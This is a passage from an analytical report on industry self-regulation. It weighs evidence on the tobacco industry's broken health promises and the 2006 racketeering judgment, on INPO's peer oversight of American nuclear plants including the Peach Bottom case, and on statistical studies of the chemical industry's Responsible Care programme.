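| 1962: Alan Rodgman, a chemist at Reynolds, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence in their favour "scant" | 1990: Reynolds told a school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking |
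| 1978: A Lorillard scientist wrote that the smoking habit "can never be safe" | 1978: A vice president of the Tobacco Institute said smoking might be hazardous, "And then it may not be" |

Rodgman's 1962 report also bears on what Little had told Murrow. Reynolds chemists had studied the composition of smoke in detail, and Rodgman wrote that the company had published some of their findings. Much of the rest remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic compounds or patentable material. Finding carcinogenic compounds was very close to the event Little had described, but Reynolds kept the data to itself. In the company's defence, Little spoke for the joint committee and had no authority over a member's laboratory.

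Cummings and colleagues also searched a government database of more than 63,000 references on smoking and health for papers by 29 executives, industry scientists and leaders of the research committee. They found fewer than 100, which they took as a sign that the industry was not sharing its results. A comparison with scientists in another industry would have made the figure easier to interpret, and the 29 names included several executives who would not normally publish research.

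A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, bears on the industry's pledge to cooperate with public health officials. Panzer wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had consisted partly of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought the strategy had worked in the courts and in politics but was failing with the public, and he proposed giving people alternative explanations of the disease figures, such as inborn differences between smokers and non-smokers.

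These papers are good evidence of what particular people knew, but weaker evidence of what the sponsors believed when they published the advertisement. Teague was a young chemist in 1953, and his survey does not establish what his company's president thought. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that many of its officials expected at the time that the cancer claims would prove false. It is much harder to believe that they still thought so by the 1960s, since the companies' own laboratories had reported carcinogens in the smoke.

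### What smokers believed

The companies have argued in court that smokers always knew the risks, and there is some evidence for this. Pontius cites a 1949 Gallup poll in which more than half of smokers said that cigarettes were harmful and that they had tried to quit. But smokers could believe that cigarettes were harmful without knowing that they cause cancer. In January 1954, the month of the advertisement, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In September 1999, 92% did.

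Cummings and colleagues collected polls showing that smokers' knowledge of the health risks remained incomplete and that the companies knew it. A 1959 survey for Philip Morris found that many smokers considered cigarettes bad for them but worried little about health effects beyond throat irritation. In a 1970 study for Reynolds, 68% of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or did not know. In a 1995 national survey, 30 to 40% of smokers did not acknowledge that smoking raised their own risk of heart disease and cancer.

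The article concludes that the broken promises left the public misinformed. The polls are consistent with that, but they cannot separate the effect of the Frank Statement from the effects of decades of advertising and smokers' reluctance to believe bad news about themselves. The polls also show that public knowledge improved greatly while the industry was still denying the link. It might have improved sooner without the denials, but the polls cannot show how much sooner.

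### The 2006 judgment

On 22 September 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime that also allows civil suits. A judge heard the case without a jury. The US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that the trial opened in September 2004 and the court ruled on 17 August 2006.

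In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) held that the companies had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she traced the conspiracy to the 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel. She rejected the companies' account of the research committee, calling it a "sophisticated public relations vehicle" built on the premise of independent research and used to deny the harms of smoking. She also treated Special Projects as part of the joint research that executives and lawyers directed.

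Kessler found that the evidence that smoking causes disease grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists had not yet agreed. The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 represented a consensus, and the companies knew it. The advertisement's claim that there was "no proof" was therefore easier to defend in 1954 than when the industry repeated it after 1964. She nonetheless found that the companies had begun a joint campaign of false denial in the 1950s, when they already acknowledged a link between smoking and disease in internal documents.

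The sanctions were modest for a finding of this kind, and they came very late. The government had sought an estimated $280 billion of the companies' revenue, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only remedies aimed at future violations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* barred the companies from making false statements about cigarettes and from reviving the council, and required them to publish corrections. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, appeals and delays kept the corrections out of newspapers and off television until 2017, 63 years after the Frank Statement. A penalty so distant could hardly have deterred the executives who signed the statement.

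The court files are strong evidence of what the companies knew and intended, but they have gaps. In 2004 the court found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated its order to preserve documents, and fined the company $2.75 million. Researchers got the surviving papers largely through lawyers who were looking for proof of deceit, so the proportion of damning memos in a collection such as Connecticut's is a poor guide to the proportion in the companies' files.

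The tobacco companies may not be typical either. Such a large archive exists because the industry's conduct led to enormous lawsuits, and an industry that kept its word would be unlikely to leave one. Cigarettes are also an unusual product. A chemical company can keep a safety promise by repairing a valve and go on selling the same chemicals, but a tobacco company that told its customers everything it knew would have given them a strong reason to stop buying cigarettes.

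### The 1964 advertising code

Unlike the Frank Statement, the industry's next major promise carried formal penalties. In the spring of 1964, with the Federal Trade Commission planning to require health warnings, nine cigarette companies announced a Cigarette Advertising Code. According to a reference article published by EBSCO, the companies wanted to show Congress and the public that the industry was willing to regulate itself. The code was therefore probably an attempt to pre-empt regulation. It prohibited advertising aimed at people under 21 and positive health claims.

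The code's administrator had unusual powers for an industry scheme. Time reported that he would have an absolute veto over all advertising, and that he could not have any connection with the industry or own its shares. A company that defied the veto faced a penalty of up to $100,000. According to Time's *Tobacco*, the companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey. *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) describes a system meant to screen advertisements before publication and monitor them afterwards. If it had worked as planned, it would have exposed almost every violation.

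It is unclear whether Meyner ever imposed a fine. A lack of fines would prove little by itself, since a company might simply withdraw an advertisement he had vetoed. But the maximum fine of $100,000 was small. If the nine companies had shared the $150 million spent in 1959 equally, each would have spent nearly $17 million, and the maximum fine would have been about 0.6% of that. A successful campaign could easily have been worth more to a company than the fine.

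Pontius examined cigarette advertising from 1950 to 1965 and concluded that the code had failed to change the ads' main thrust. His study ended too soon after the code began to detect a slow improvement, but later evidence does not suggest there was one. According to the American Lung Association, Kessler found that the companies had marketed cigarettes to children for decades. *Key Principles of Promotion and Rationales for Regulation*, a chapter in a US National Cancer Institute monograph, lists the failure of the industry's self-regulation among the arguments for regulating tobacco promotion.

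Another weakness of the rule on health claims was that an advertisement could imply a cigarette was safer without saying so. Pollay and Dewhirst reviewed roughly 150 internal documents and found that advisers had urged companies to replace explicit health claims with suggestive images and wording, because the claims reminded smokers of the danger. In 1966, two years after the code's adoption, a Philip Morris report on the market for a "health cigarette" advised that "the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration". It recommended a radically different filter that need not be any more effective. A company could follow that advice without printing a health claim that Meyner could veto.

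## Inspection files and interviews: nuclear utilities and INPO

The tobacco companies' advertising code let one outsider veto advertisements. American nuclear utilities went much further in 1979, when they agreed to let a separate institute send engineers into their plants and grade how well each company ran its reactors.

### Why utilities founded INPO

After the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that obeying the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was not enough to make plants safe. The commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The utilities founded INPO in 1979.

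The utilities had a lot of money at stake. Ellis, a former head of INPO, counted 237 reactors ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled, with billions of dollars lost, in the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). The commentator Jack Devanney argues that the Three Mile Island accident also made utilities notice that the Price-Anderson Act, a liability law, in effect made them each other's insurers. A badly run plant in Pennsylvania could therefore cost a utility in California a great deal.

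Utilities also found it easier to cooperate than most companies would. Ellis pointed out that they served different regions and so competed little, used nearly identical technology, and had few trade secrets. They had a strong leader in William Lee of Duke Power, and they made membership mandatory by ultimatum. A presidential report later recommended that oil companies adopt similar self-regulation for offshore drilling, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

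### From inspection to sanction

INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It evaluates plants against a written standard that covers 15 areas of performance and often exceeds federal requirements. A team visits each plant about every two years. A full peer review brings 18 to 25 specialists, who watch staff at work and control room crews handling simulated emergencies. Smaller teams visit midway between full reviews. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, which means many of the inspectors run plants themselves.

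The team writes up the weaknesses it finds, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The team then presents its results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. Team members often add impressions they cannot yet prove, hoping the company will deal with a problem before it affects the plant.

INPO has also shared ratings with other chief executives, who meet at its annual conference and make up its board. A poor rating can therefore embarrass a chief executive in front of the people best able to judge the plant. INPO's chapter lists the plant-specific details of evaluations among the things members keep private, so a chief executive might know that another company's plant is in trouble without having read the findings.

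If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive can approach the utility's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Suspension is a stronger threat than expulsion from most trade associations because members have told INPO to send their evaluation reports to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Ellis told a presidential commission in 2010 that INPO's rating also affects what a utility pays for insurance, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010). Devanney believes a utility would find it nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

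Ellis also testified that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had fixed specific safety problems. This would be evidence that those companies kept their safety commitments even when doing so was expensive, but the published account does not name the plants.

### What the NRC leaves to INPO

The NRC leaves INPO one regulatory task, accrediting training. A 1993 federal rule sets requirements for training plant staff, and the NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that a utility meets them. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive vice president called accreditation the one thing INPO does that is directly tied to NRC regulation. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which has 16 to 24 members, makes the decisions. Five members sit on each case, three of them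 from outside the nuclear utilities. Utilities must renew their accreditation every six years, and the NRC checks the process annually.

The two bodies otherwise work separately, at least formally. The NRC inspects for compliance with federal rules and can fine a company or shut its plant, while INPO has no legal authority. However, the NRC uses operating data that INPO collects. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it tells the utility to report the violation and, if the utility does not, makes sure the NRC learns of it.

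In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants had to read INPO's reports, but they could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. But GAO did find that the NRC had cut the number of special team inspections of plant management in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. It also found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. The NRC issued about 90 such notices a year, so it withheld roughly one in sixteen of the notices it could have issued.

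### Rees's interviews

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on interviews, was the first detailed study of how this system worked. The title refers to each utility's dependence on the worst operator in the country, since an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Rees claimed that Three Mile Island had led to an extraordinary transformation in how utilities ran their plants, and that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful.

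Rees called the arrangement "communitarian regulation". It depended partly on an industrial morality, a shared view of how a responsible company runs a reactor, and partly on pressure from other members of the community. Rees and Neil Gunningham later complained that economists neglect groups. INPO is probably the best case for the institutional view.

Interviews may overstate how much INPO mattered. People who have spent years building INPO or answering to it have reason to think it was worth the effort. They may also credit it with improvements that the NRC would have demanded anyway.

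### Peach Bottom

INPO's plant files are confidential, but much of its file on Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, became public. On 11 January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the head of a special committee of directors at the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. He set out the history of the plant's problems, attached 17 documents and asked the company to show the letter to the NRC. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it later that month.

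| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds clear evidence of decline | |
| December 1985 | Rates the plant 5, the lowest category | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management; a senior official writes to the chief executive |
| October 1986 | Rates the plant 4 | |
| 31 March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| August 1987 | Briefs a committee of the company's directors | Questions the recovery plan |
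| September 1987 | Rates the plant 5 again | Rejects the company's account of the causes |
| January 1988 | Sends the directors its letter and recommendations | |

In its report on the 1984 evaluation, INPO told the company's chief executive, Lee Everett, that managers at the plant were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO brought the next evaluation forward because of its concerns. After that visit, Pate wrote that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that INPO sent Everett a special letter.

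In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO had warned its members about similar mistakes in December 1983 and later sent a detailed report. A training coordinator at the plant put the report on the operators' required reading list, but an engineer removed it. None of the four operators involved had graduated from the plant's accredited initial training, but all four had passed a test on control rods in the previous few months, with scores between 82% and 93%. INPO's investigator concluded that poor training was not a major cause. Accreditation could show that the plant taught the right material, but it did little to predict how the crew would behave on shift.

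The plant had improved slightly by October 1986. INPO counted 23 recurring or unresolved findings, down from 25 the year before and 26 the year before that. It also attributed 20 incidents over the previous 22 months to inadequate supervision of operators.

Late that year the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who reported what they saw to the company's managers and, when that failed, to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

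The company's investigators then heard allegations that almost every control room operator had been inattentive or asleep at some point. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having paper-ball fights, and at least one reported an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company at first refused INPO access to the interview notes, and INPO did not see them until December 1987.

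Everett had asked INPO for help soon after the shutdown, and INPO formed a panel of an INPO adviser and four executives from other utilities. Both the panel and Pate thought the company was blaming the operators for a failure that began at head office. In August 1987 Pate told the directors' committee that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any changes were unlikely to last. When INPO's team presented further problems in October, Everett asked, in effect, whether they realised the company had just reorganised.

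Pate's letter in January called the conduct on shift "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office seemed to have been held to account. He wanted the letter to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and every director. Austin told the NRC that management accepted full responsibility and was searching outside the company for someone to lead its nuclear operations. Austin and Everett had left by the time the reactors restarted in 1989.

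### Did peer pressure work?

A defender of INPO could make a good case from this history. INPO noticed the decline 27 months before the shutdown and traced it to the company's management. It went back repeatedly, eventually bypassed the executives to complain to the directors, and asked for more than it expected the NRC to require. If Pate was right about the recovery plan, a regulator acting alone might have let the plant restart with the same people in charge.

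But the company resisted this pressure for more than two years, and its rating improved only from category 5 to category 4. Even that improvement was doubtful, given what witnesses later said about the months before the shutdown. INPO's inspectors apparently did not discover that operators were sleeping on duty, and the engineers who knew told the NRC. Pate's chronology lists no approach to the directors before August 1987, five months after the NRC's order.

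The second reading fits the period before the shutdown better. INPO's low ratings were a good warning of trouble, but they did not bring the plant under control. The NRC's warnings had achieved no more. In November 1986 its chairman met Everett privately to express concern about the plant, with little obvious result. The shutdown order made the company act, and INPO had more influence afterwards, when the directors had two idle reactors and needed the NRC's permission to restart them.

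Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given plenty of warning, but the attached letters and evaluations were written at the time and support that claim. It is harder to say how typical the case was, because a utility that quietly fixed its problems after a bad exit meeting would have left no public record. Peach Bottom therefore probably makes INPO look less effective than it was.

### The industry's record since 1979

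American plants improved after INPO was set up. A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and around 91% by 2010, according to Ellis's testimony. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of what it had been. Most of the gain in output came before 2007. In Ellis's 2015 slides, the median share of possible output that plants could deliver stayed between 90.9% and 92% from 2007 to 2014.

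Serious events are harder to track. The United States has had no reactor accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979, though around a hundred reactors were running for most of that time. This suggests that the plants became safer. INPO also counts "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of worse ones, and in 2020 it set out to halve them over ten years. Jeff Place, the executive Gallier interviewed, said the industry had beaten its target every year, but he gave no counts.

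These figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The utilities also joined just after the Three Mile Island accident, which led the NRC to tighten its rules and the companies to rethink their training. Later, competition in electricity markets gave owners another reason to keep their plants running. Reactors abroad are a poor comparison, even though INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, began about ten years later. Those reactors had different regulators, and their owners had not just experienced the accident.

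The improvements were also profitable, so they are weak evidence that utilities would keep an expensive promise. Place estimated that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown cost roughly $10 million. Seven shutdowns a year would therefore cost a reactor's owner about $70 million, and most owners would want to prevent them with or without INPO. INPO may still have shown them how, since even a large company can overlook such savings, as Dow Chemical did.

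Outside researchers could run a better test if INPO published its plant ratings. They could check whether plants that narrowly received a poor rating improved faster than similar plants that narrowly avoided one, and how well the ratings predicted later accidents and shutdowns.

### Secrecy and deference

Critics object to the secrecy mainly because it keeps information from the public. Tom Walsh, co-chair of a citizens' group called Retire Nine Mile One, complained that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog and eliminated the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed. Another group, Public Citizen, obtained INPO's reports, compared them with the NRC's public ones, and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The comparison is good evidence that the public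 was not told about these problems, but weaker evidence that the NRC was unaware of them, because NRC inspectors could read INPO's reports at the plants.

GAO gave an example of how safety information stopped reaching the public. In February 1990 NRC staff were drafting a notice about relief valves that three plants had set incorrectly, a fault that could disable a safety system. INPO sent its members a report on the valves first, and the NRC abandoned its notice. Companies still had to report individual incidents publicly, but the public did not get the NRC's judgement that other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already written to the utilities.

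INPO's defenders reply that confidentiality makes people candid. A manager might well hide a weakness from inspectors if the inspectors' report could turn up in a lawsuit or a newspaper, and INPO expects members to keep its documents out of litigation. Ellis listed confidentiality among the things that helped INPO hold members to account. The need for candor is a reasonable argument for protecting what workers tell an inspector, but a weaker one for keeping a plant's overall rating secret for decades. People living near Peach Bottom could not have known that INPO had put the plant in its lowest category 15 months before the NRC closed it.

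Some critics thought the NRC had surrendered to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The report also cites a government audit which found that the companies, not the NRC, had first identified all 16 significant events of 1993. A plant's own staff will usually be the first to see something go wrong, so this finding is only weak evidence of lax regulation, but it does show that the NRC depended heavily on the staff's honesty.

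Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that INPO accused the NRC's regional staff of interfering in the management of many plants, and that the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, asked the agency's inspector general to look into it. The complaint suggests that the NRC was not leaving the utilities alone. But POGO reports that some inspectors told the inspector general in 1993 that their superiors discouraged them from finding violations.

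The charge of deference has become more pressing in 2026. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026, E&E News) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer plant inspections. Peach Bottom is a reason for caution, because INPO had found the poor safety culture there but could not correct it without the NRC.

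### The new reactor firms

The NRC was planning to inspect less just as companies that had never run a reactor were entering the industry. The Department of Energy had chosen nine companies for a pilot programme to have new reactors sustaining fission by 4 July 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Joining is an early indication of which companies want to take part, though it is not the same as a utility's full membership, and many of the newcomers are years away from having a plant for INPO to inspect.

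| Company in the pilot | Position on INPO in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | In the supplier programme |
| Oklo | Hoped to join, possibly that year |
| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Made no commitment but said it was possible |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

An adviser to Aalo told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully while the company did not know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. He also said that adapting INPO's methods to small reactors raised questions. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said more bluntly that the companies are trying to make money, and that people who have not seen INPO improve a plant's reliability tend to regard it as more red tape. The companies also have designs to protect. Place accepted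 that this was understandable and said INPO was drawing up non-disclosure agreements so that it could talk to some of them.

Place argued that newcomers should join INPO because a serious accident at any plant, including theirs, would create problems for the whole industry. The same argument persuaded the utilities in 1979. He added that many of INPO's lessons apply to any reactor, because people make mistakes in all of them and much of the equipment outside the reactor is similar. INPO had experience with one of the new types, having helped a gas-cooled plant in China move from construction to operation. Place told Camacho that INPO had 11 reactor vendors in its supplier programme, non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies and early contacts with another five. He said these were most of the leading firms, so the pilot makes INPO's position look worse than it is across the industry.

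Still, the new firms lack several conditions that Ellis thought had made INPO possible. They compete with one another for investors and customers, use different technologies, and have trade secrets. They have not been through an accident together. A start-up with no operating reactors also has less to lose from damage to the industry's reputation than a utility with ten, so in economic theory it is more likely to free ride.

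Regulation may bring some newcomers into INPO's programmes. A company that licenses its plant under either of the NRC's two established procedures must meet the training rule, and INPO has been working with newcomers to adapt accreditation to their needs. The Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorises reactors in the pilot, and Place said in January that INPO had not decided what to do about them. Camacho says insurers may be more persuasive because they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

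## Plant-level statistics: the chemical industry's Responsible Care

Responsible Care is easier to study than INPO because most chemical companies never joined, which lets researchers compare members with non-members. King and Lenox counted 130 members among about 1,500 American chemical firms in 1990, though those members owned roughly a third of the plants. Both groups had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year, and researchers have used these reports to follow the same plants for a decade or more.

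### What members agreed to do

The companies had a shared reputation to repair. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between one chemical company and another. Canadian companies commissioned their own polls and got similar results, according to a case study in the book *Voluntary Codes*.

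The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. It has ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Three codes deal with running a plant: pollution prevention, process safety, and employee health and safety. Two cover suppliers, distributors and customers, and one covers neighbours and emergencies.

The codes list activities rather than results. The pollution prevention code, for example, requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but lets each company decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by designing a cleaner process or by using less paper in its offices.

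Once a year each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report until the association made certification compulsory in 2005. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had not expelled any. It had only begun to contact members that were making slow progress and offer them help.

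### Who joined

King and Lenox found that the code attracted the two groups economic theory predicts, companies with a valuable reputation to protect and companies with poor records. They measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals were more likely to be members in 1990. So were companies in dirtier lines of business and companies whose plants emitted more than other plants of the same size and type.

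The high emissions are evidence of adverse selection, though members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. Membership reached 160 by 1996, and the companies that joined late resembled the original members. A forecaster who learned in the 1990s that a chemical company belonged to Responsible Care should therefore have expected its plants to be somewhat dirtier than average for their type.

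### Did members cut pollution faster?

Recruiting dirty companies would have been a success if they had cleaned up faster after joining. King and Lenox tested this with the Toxics Release Inventory, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) register to which larger plants have reported their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. They weighted each chemical by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency rules, because the listed chemicals vary widely in how harmful they are, from food colouring to phosgene, a chemical weapon. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's weighted total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business that year.

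The sample covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. In the first model, which adjusts for size, visibility and current emissions, members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. The difference was statistically significant but modest, at about a ninth of a standard deviation in the yearly change at company level.

The second model uses fixed effects, which give each company its own baseline. This removes the influence of any differences between companies that stayed the same throughout the period, such as old equipment or cautious management. However, the membership estimate then depends only on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The estimated gap was larger than in the first model (0.070 against 0.045 on the same scale), but its margin of error was almost three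 times as wide. The result is therefore too imprecise to show that members did as well as other companies.

King and Lenox also compared the three years before the code with the seven years after it. Before 1990, companies that already belonged to the association were cutting their emissions about as fast as the rest. Afterwards, the whole industry cut emissions faster, but the pace increased more among non-members.

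| Model | Increase in yearly rate of emission cuts after 1990, non-members | Same, members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Companies, with fixed effects | 11.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Plants | 13.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Plants, with fixed effects | 19.3 points | 10.7 points |

The gap between members and non-members is statistically significant in all four rows. This is the best evidence in the study because it compares each group's record after 1990 with its own earlier record, but it has more than one possible explanation. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned the attention of activists and regulators towards companies outside it, in which case Responsible Care would have reduced pollution mainly among companies that had not signed up. Alternatively, if members had overstated their emissions in 1990, they may have had fewer easy cuts left to make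 than the figures imply.

Each model explains only a small part of the variation between plants. Emissions tend to stay level for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment, and an accident can make one year look much worse than the next. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but that decline includes cuts made by non-members.

### Correcting for selection with sister plants

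A fixed-effects model cannot control for differences that change over time. If a company joins the code because it is about to expand a dirty product line and expects criticism, its emissions will then rise and joining will look like the cause. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables, which make a company more likely to join but have no other influence on the pollution of the plant under study.

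In the study's example, if regulators or neighbours force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has already paid part of the cost of following the code and becomes more likely to join. When it joins, all its plants join, including one in Louisiana where nothing else has changed. For the Louisiana plant, pressure in New Jersey therefore works rather like random assignment to the programme.

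To illustrate the calculation with hypothetical numbers, suppose 100 plants have sister plants that face strict local rules, and another 100 have sister plants that do not. In the first group, 60 plants have joined the code and pollution averages 103 units. In the second, 40 have joined and pollution averages 100 units. Membership is therefore 20 percentage points higher in the first group, and average pollution is 3 units higher. If membership is the only reason for the difference in pollution, joining must have raised pollution by an average of 3 ÷ 0.20, or 15 units, at the plants that joined because of their sister plants.

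The estimate depends on the assumption that sister plants affect each other only through membership. The code would look more effective than it was if Dow's engineers learned a cleaner method in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, and less effective if Dow moved dirty production to Louisiana to escape New Jersey's rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks and found no sign of such problems, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

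Companies with a single plant have no sister plants, so for the full sample the study used other instruments, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the association created Responsible Care. These early members had joined for the lobbying and advice, and many stayed. This instrument is less convincing than the one based on sister plants. About 89% of members' plants belonged to companies that had been in the association in 1988 and 1989, compared with 5% of other plants. If longstanding members differed from other companies in ways the data do not record, the instrument would carry much of the same bias it was supposed to remove.

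The working paper followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction for which companies chose to join, members emitted roughly a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than otherwise similar non-members. The correction reduced the difference to about 5%, with a 95% confidence range from 2% less to 12% more, so most of the original gap came from dirtier companies joining. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the effect separately for different periods, members polluted 7 to 9% more per employee in some of them, but those results barely met a lenient standard of statistical significance.

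The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and reports a larger effect. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. Plants in the sample were reducing their pollution by 4% a year on average, so membership offset about four years of average reductions. The published figure is preferable because it comes from the larger sample and the finished analysis, but the change from the working paper suggests that the size of the increase depends a good deal on the data and methods. Neither version shows any sign that the code reduced pollution on average.

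Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also looked for the pattern that Dawson and Segerson's theory predicts, in which some companies make the cuts while others free-ride. The code's effect differed little by the size of the plant or company. Plants that had been very dirty did better under the code than plants that had been clean, as one would expect if poor performers had the most to learn from an association's advice. But the working paper estimated that, of the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999, joining would have led just 17 to reduce their pollution intensity, while 377 would have increased it, counting only statistically significant effects.

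It is harder to say why joining a pollution code would make a plant dirtier. Regulators may inspect members less closely, or managers may feel that membership already satisfies their critics. Either would be a case of moral hazard, but the emissions data cannot show whether either happened. Like King and Lenox's study, this one compares members with non-members, so it would understate the code's benefits if the code led to cleaner technology that non-members copied.

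### Accidents

The companies had written the codes in response to an accident, and the codes covered more than pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used much of the same data to study safety and reached a far more favourable conclusion. At 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%.

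In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran count 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which companies must report to the workplace safety regulator. As an instrument for membership in Responsible Care, they used the share of a company's toxic emissions that came under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut those emissions anyway could join at little extra cost. The equipment it needed burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant, so it would not stop a worker falling or a tank exploding.

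In the uncorrected data, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. The favourable result therefore depends on the model's estimate of how many accidents members would have had if they had not joined.

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | All accidents | Process safety accidents and those linked to breaches of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1.59 | 1.19 |
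| Model's estimate with the code | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Model's estimate without the code | 4.31 | 6.70 |
| Estimated reduction | 2.99 | 5.75 |

The estimated accident rates without the code are hard to believe. The right-hand column covers a subset of the accidents in the left-hand one, so its rate cannot be higher, yet its estimate is 6.70, compared with 4.31 for the left-hand column. This can happen because the researchers fitted a separate model to each group of accidents, but it shows how uncertain the figures are. A rate of 4.31 would also mean about 340 accidents at member plants alone, more than the 304 recorded at all plants in the study. Both reductions were significant only at the 10% level, and the code had no significant effect on fatal accidents.

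Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched member plants with non-member plants that had similar measured characteristics, and estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That would be a fall of nearly 30% from the recorded rate, which is much more plausible than 69%. But matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. If more dangerous plants were more likely to join, as the emissions data suggest, this estimate would understate the benefit.

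The evidence that the code reduced accidents but not emissions is good enough to take seriously. Accidents are expensive for the company that has them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used an estimate of $26 million in property damage per accident, not counting any lawsuits or higher insurance premiums. Many of the toxic releases in the EPA's register were legal, so a company that reduced them might save nothing.

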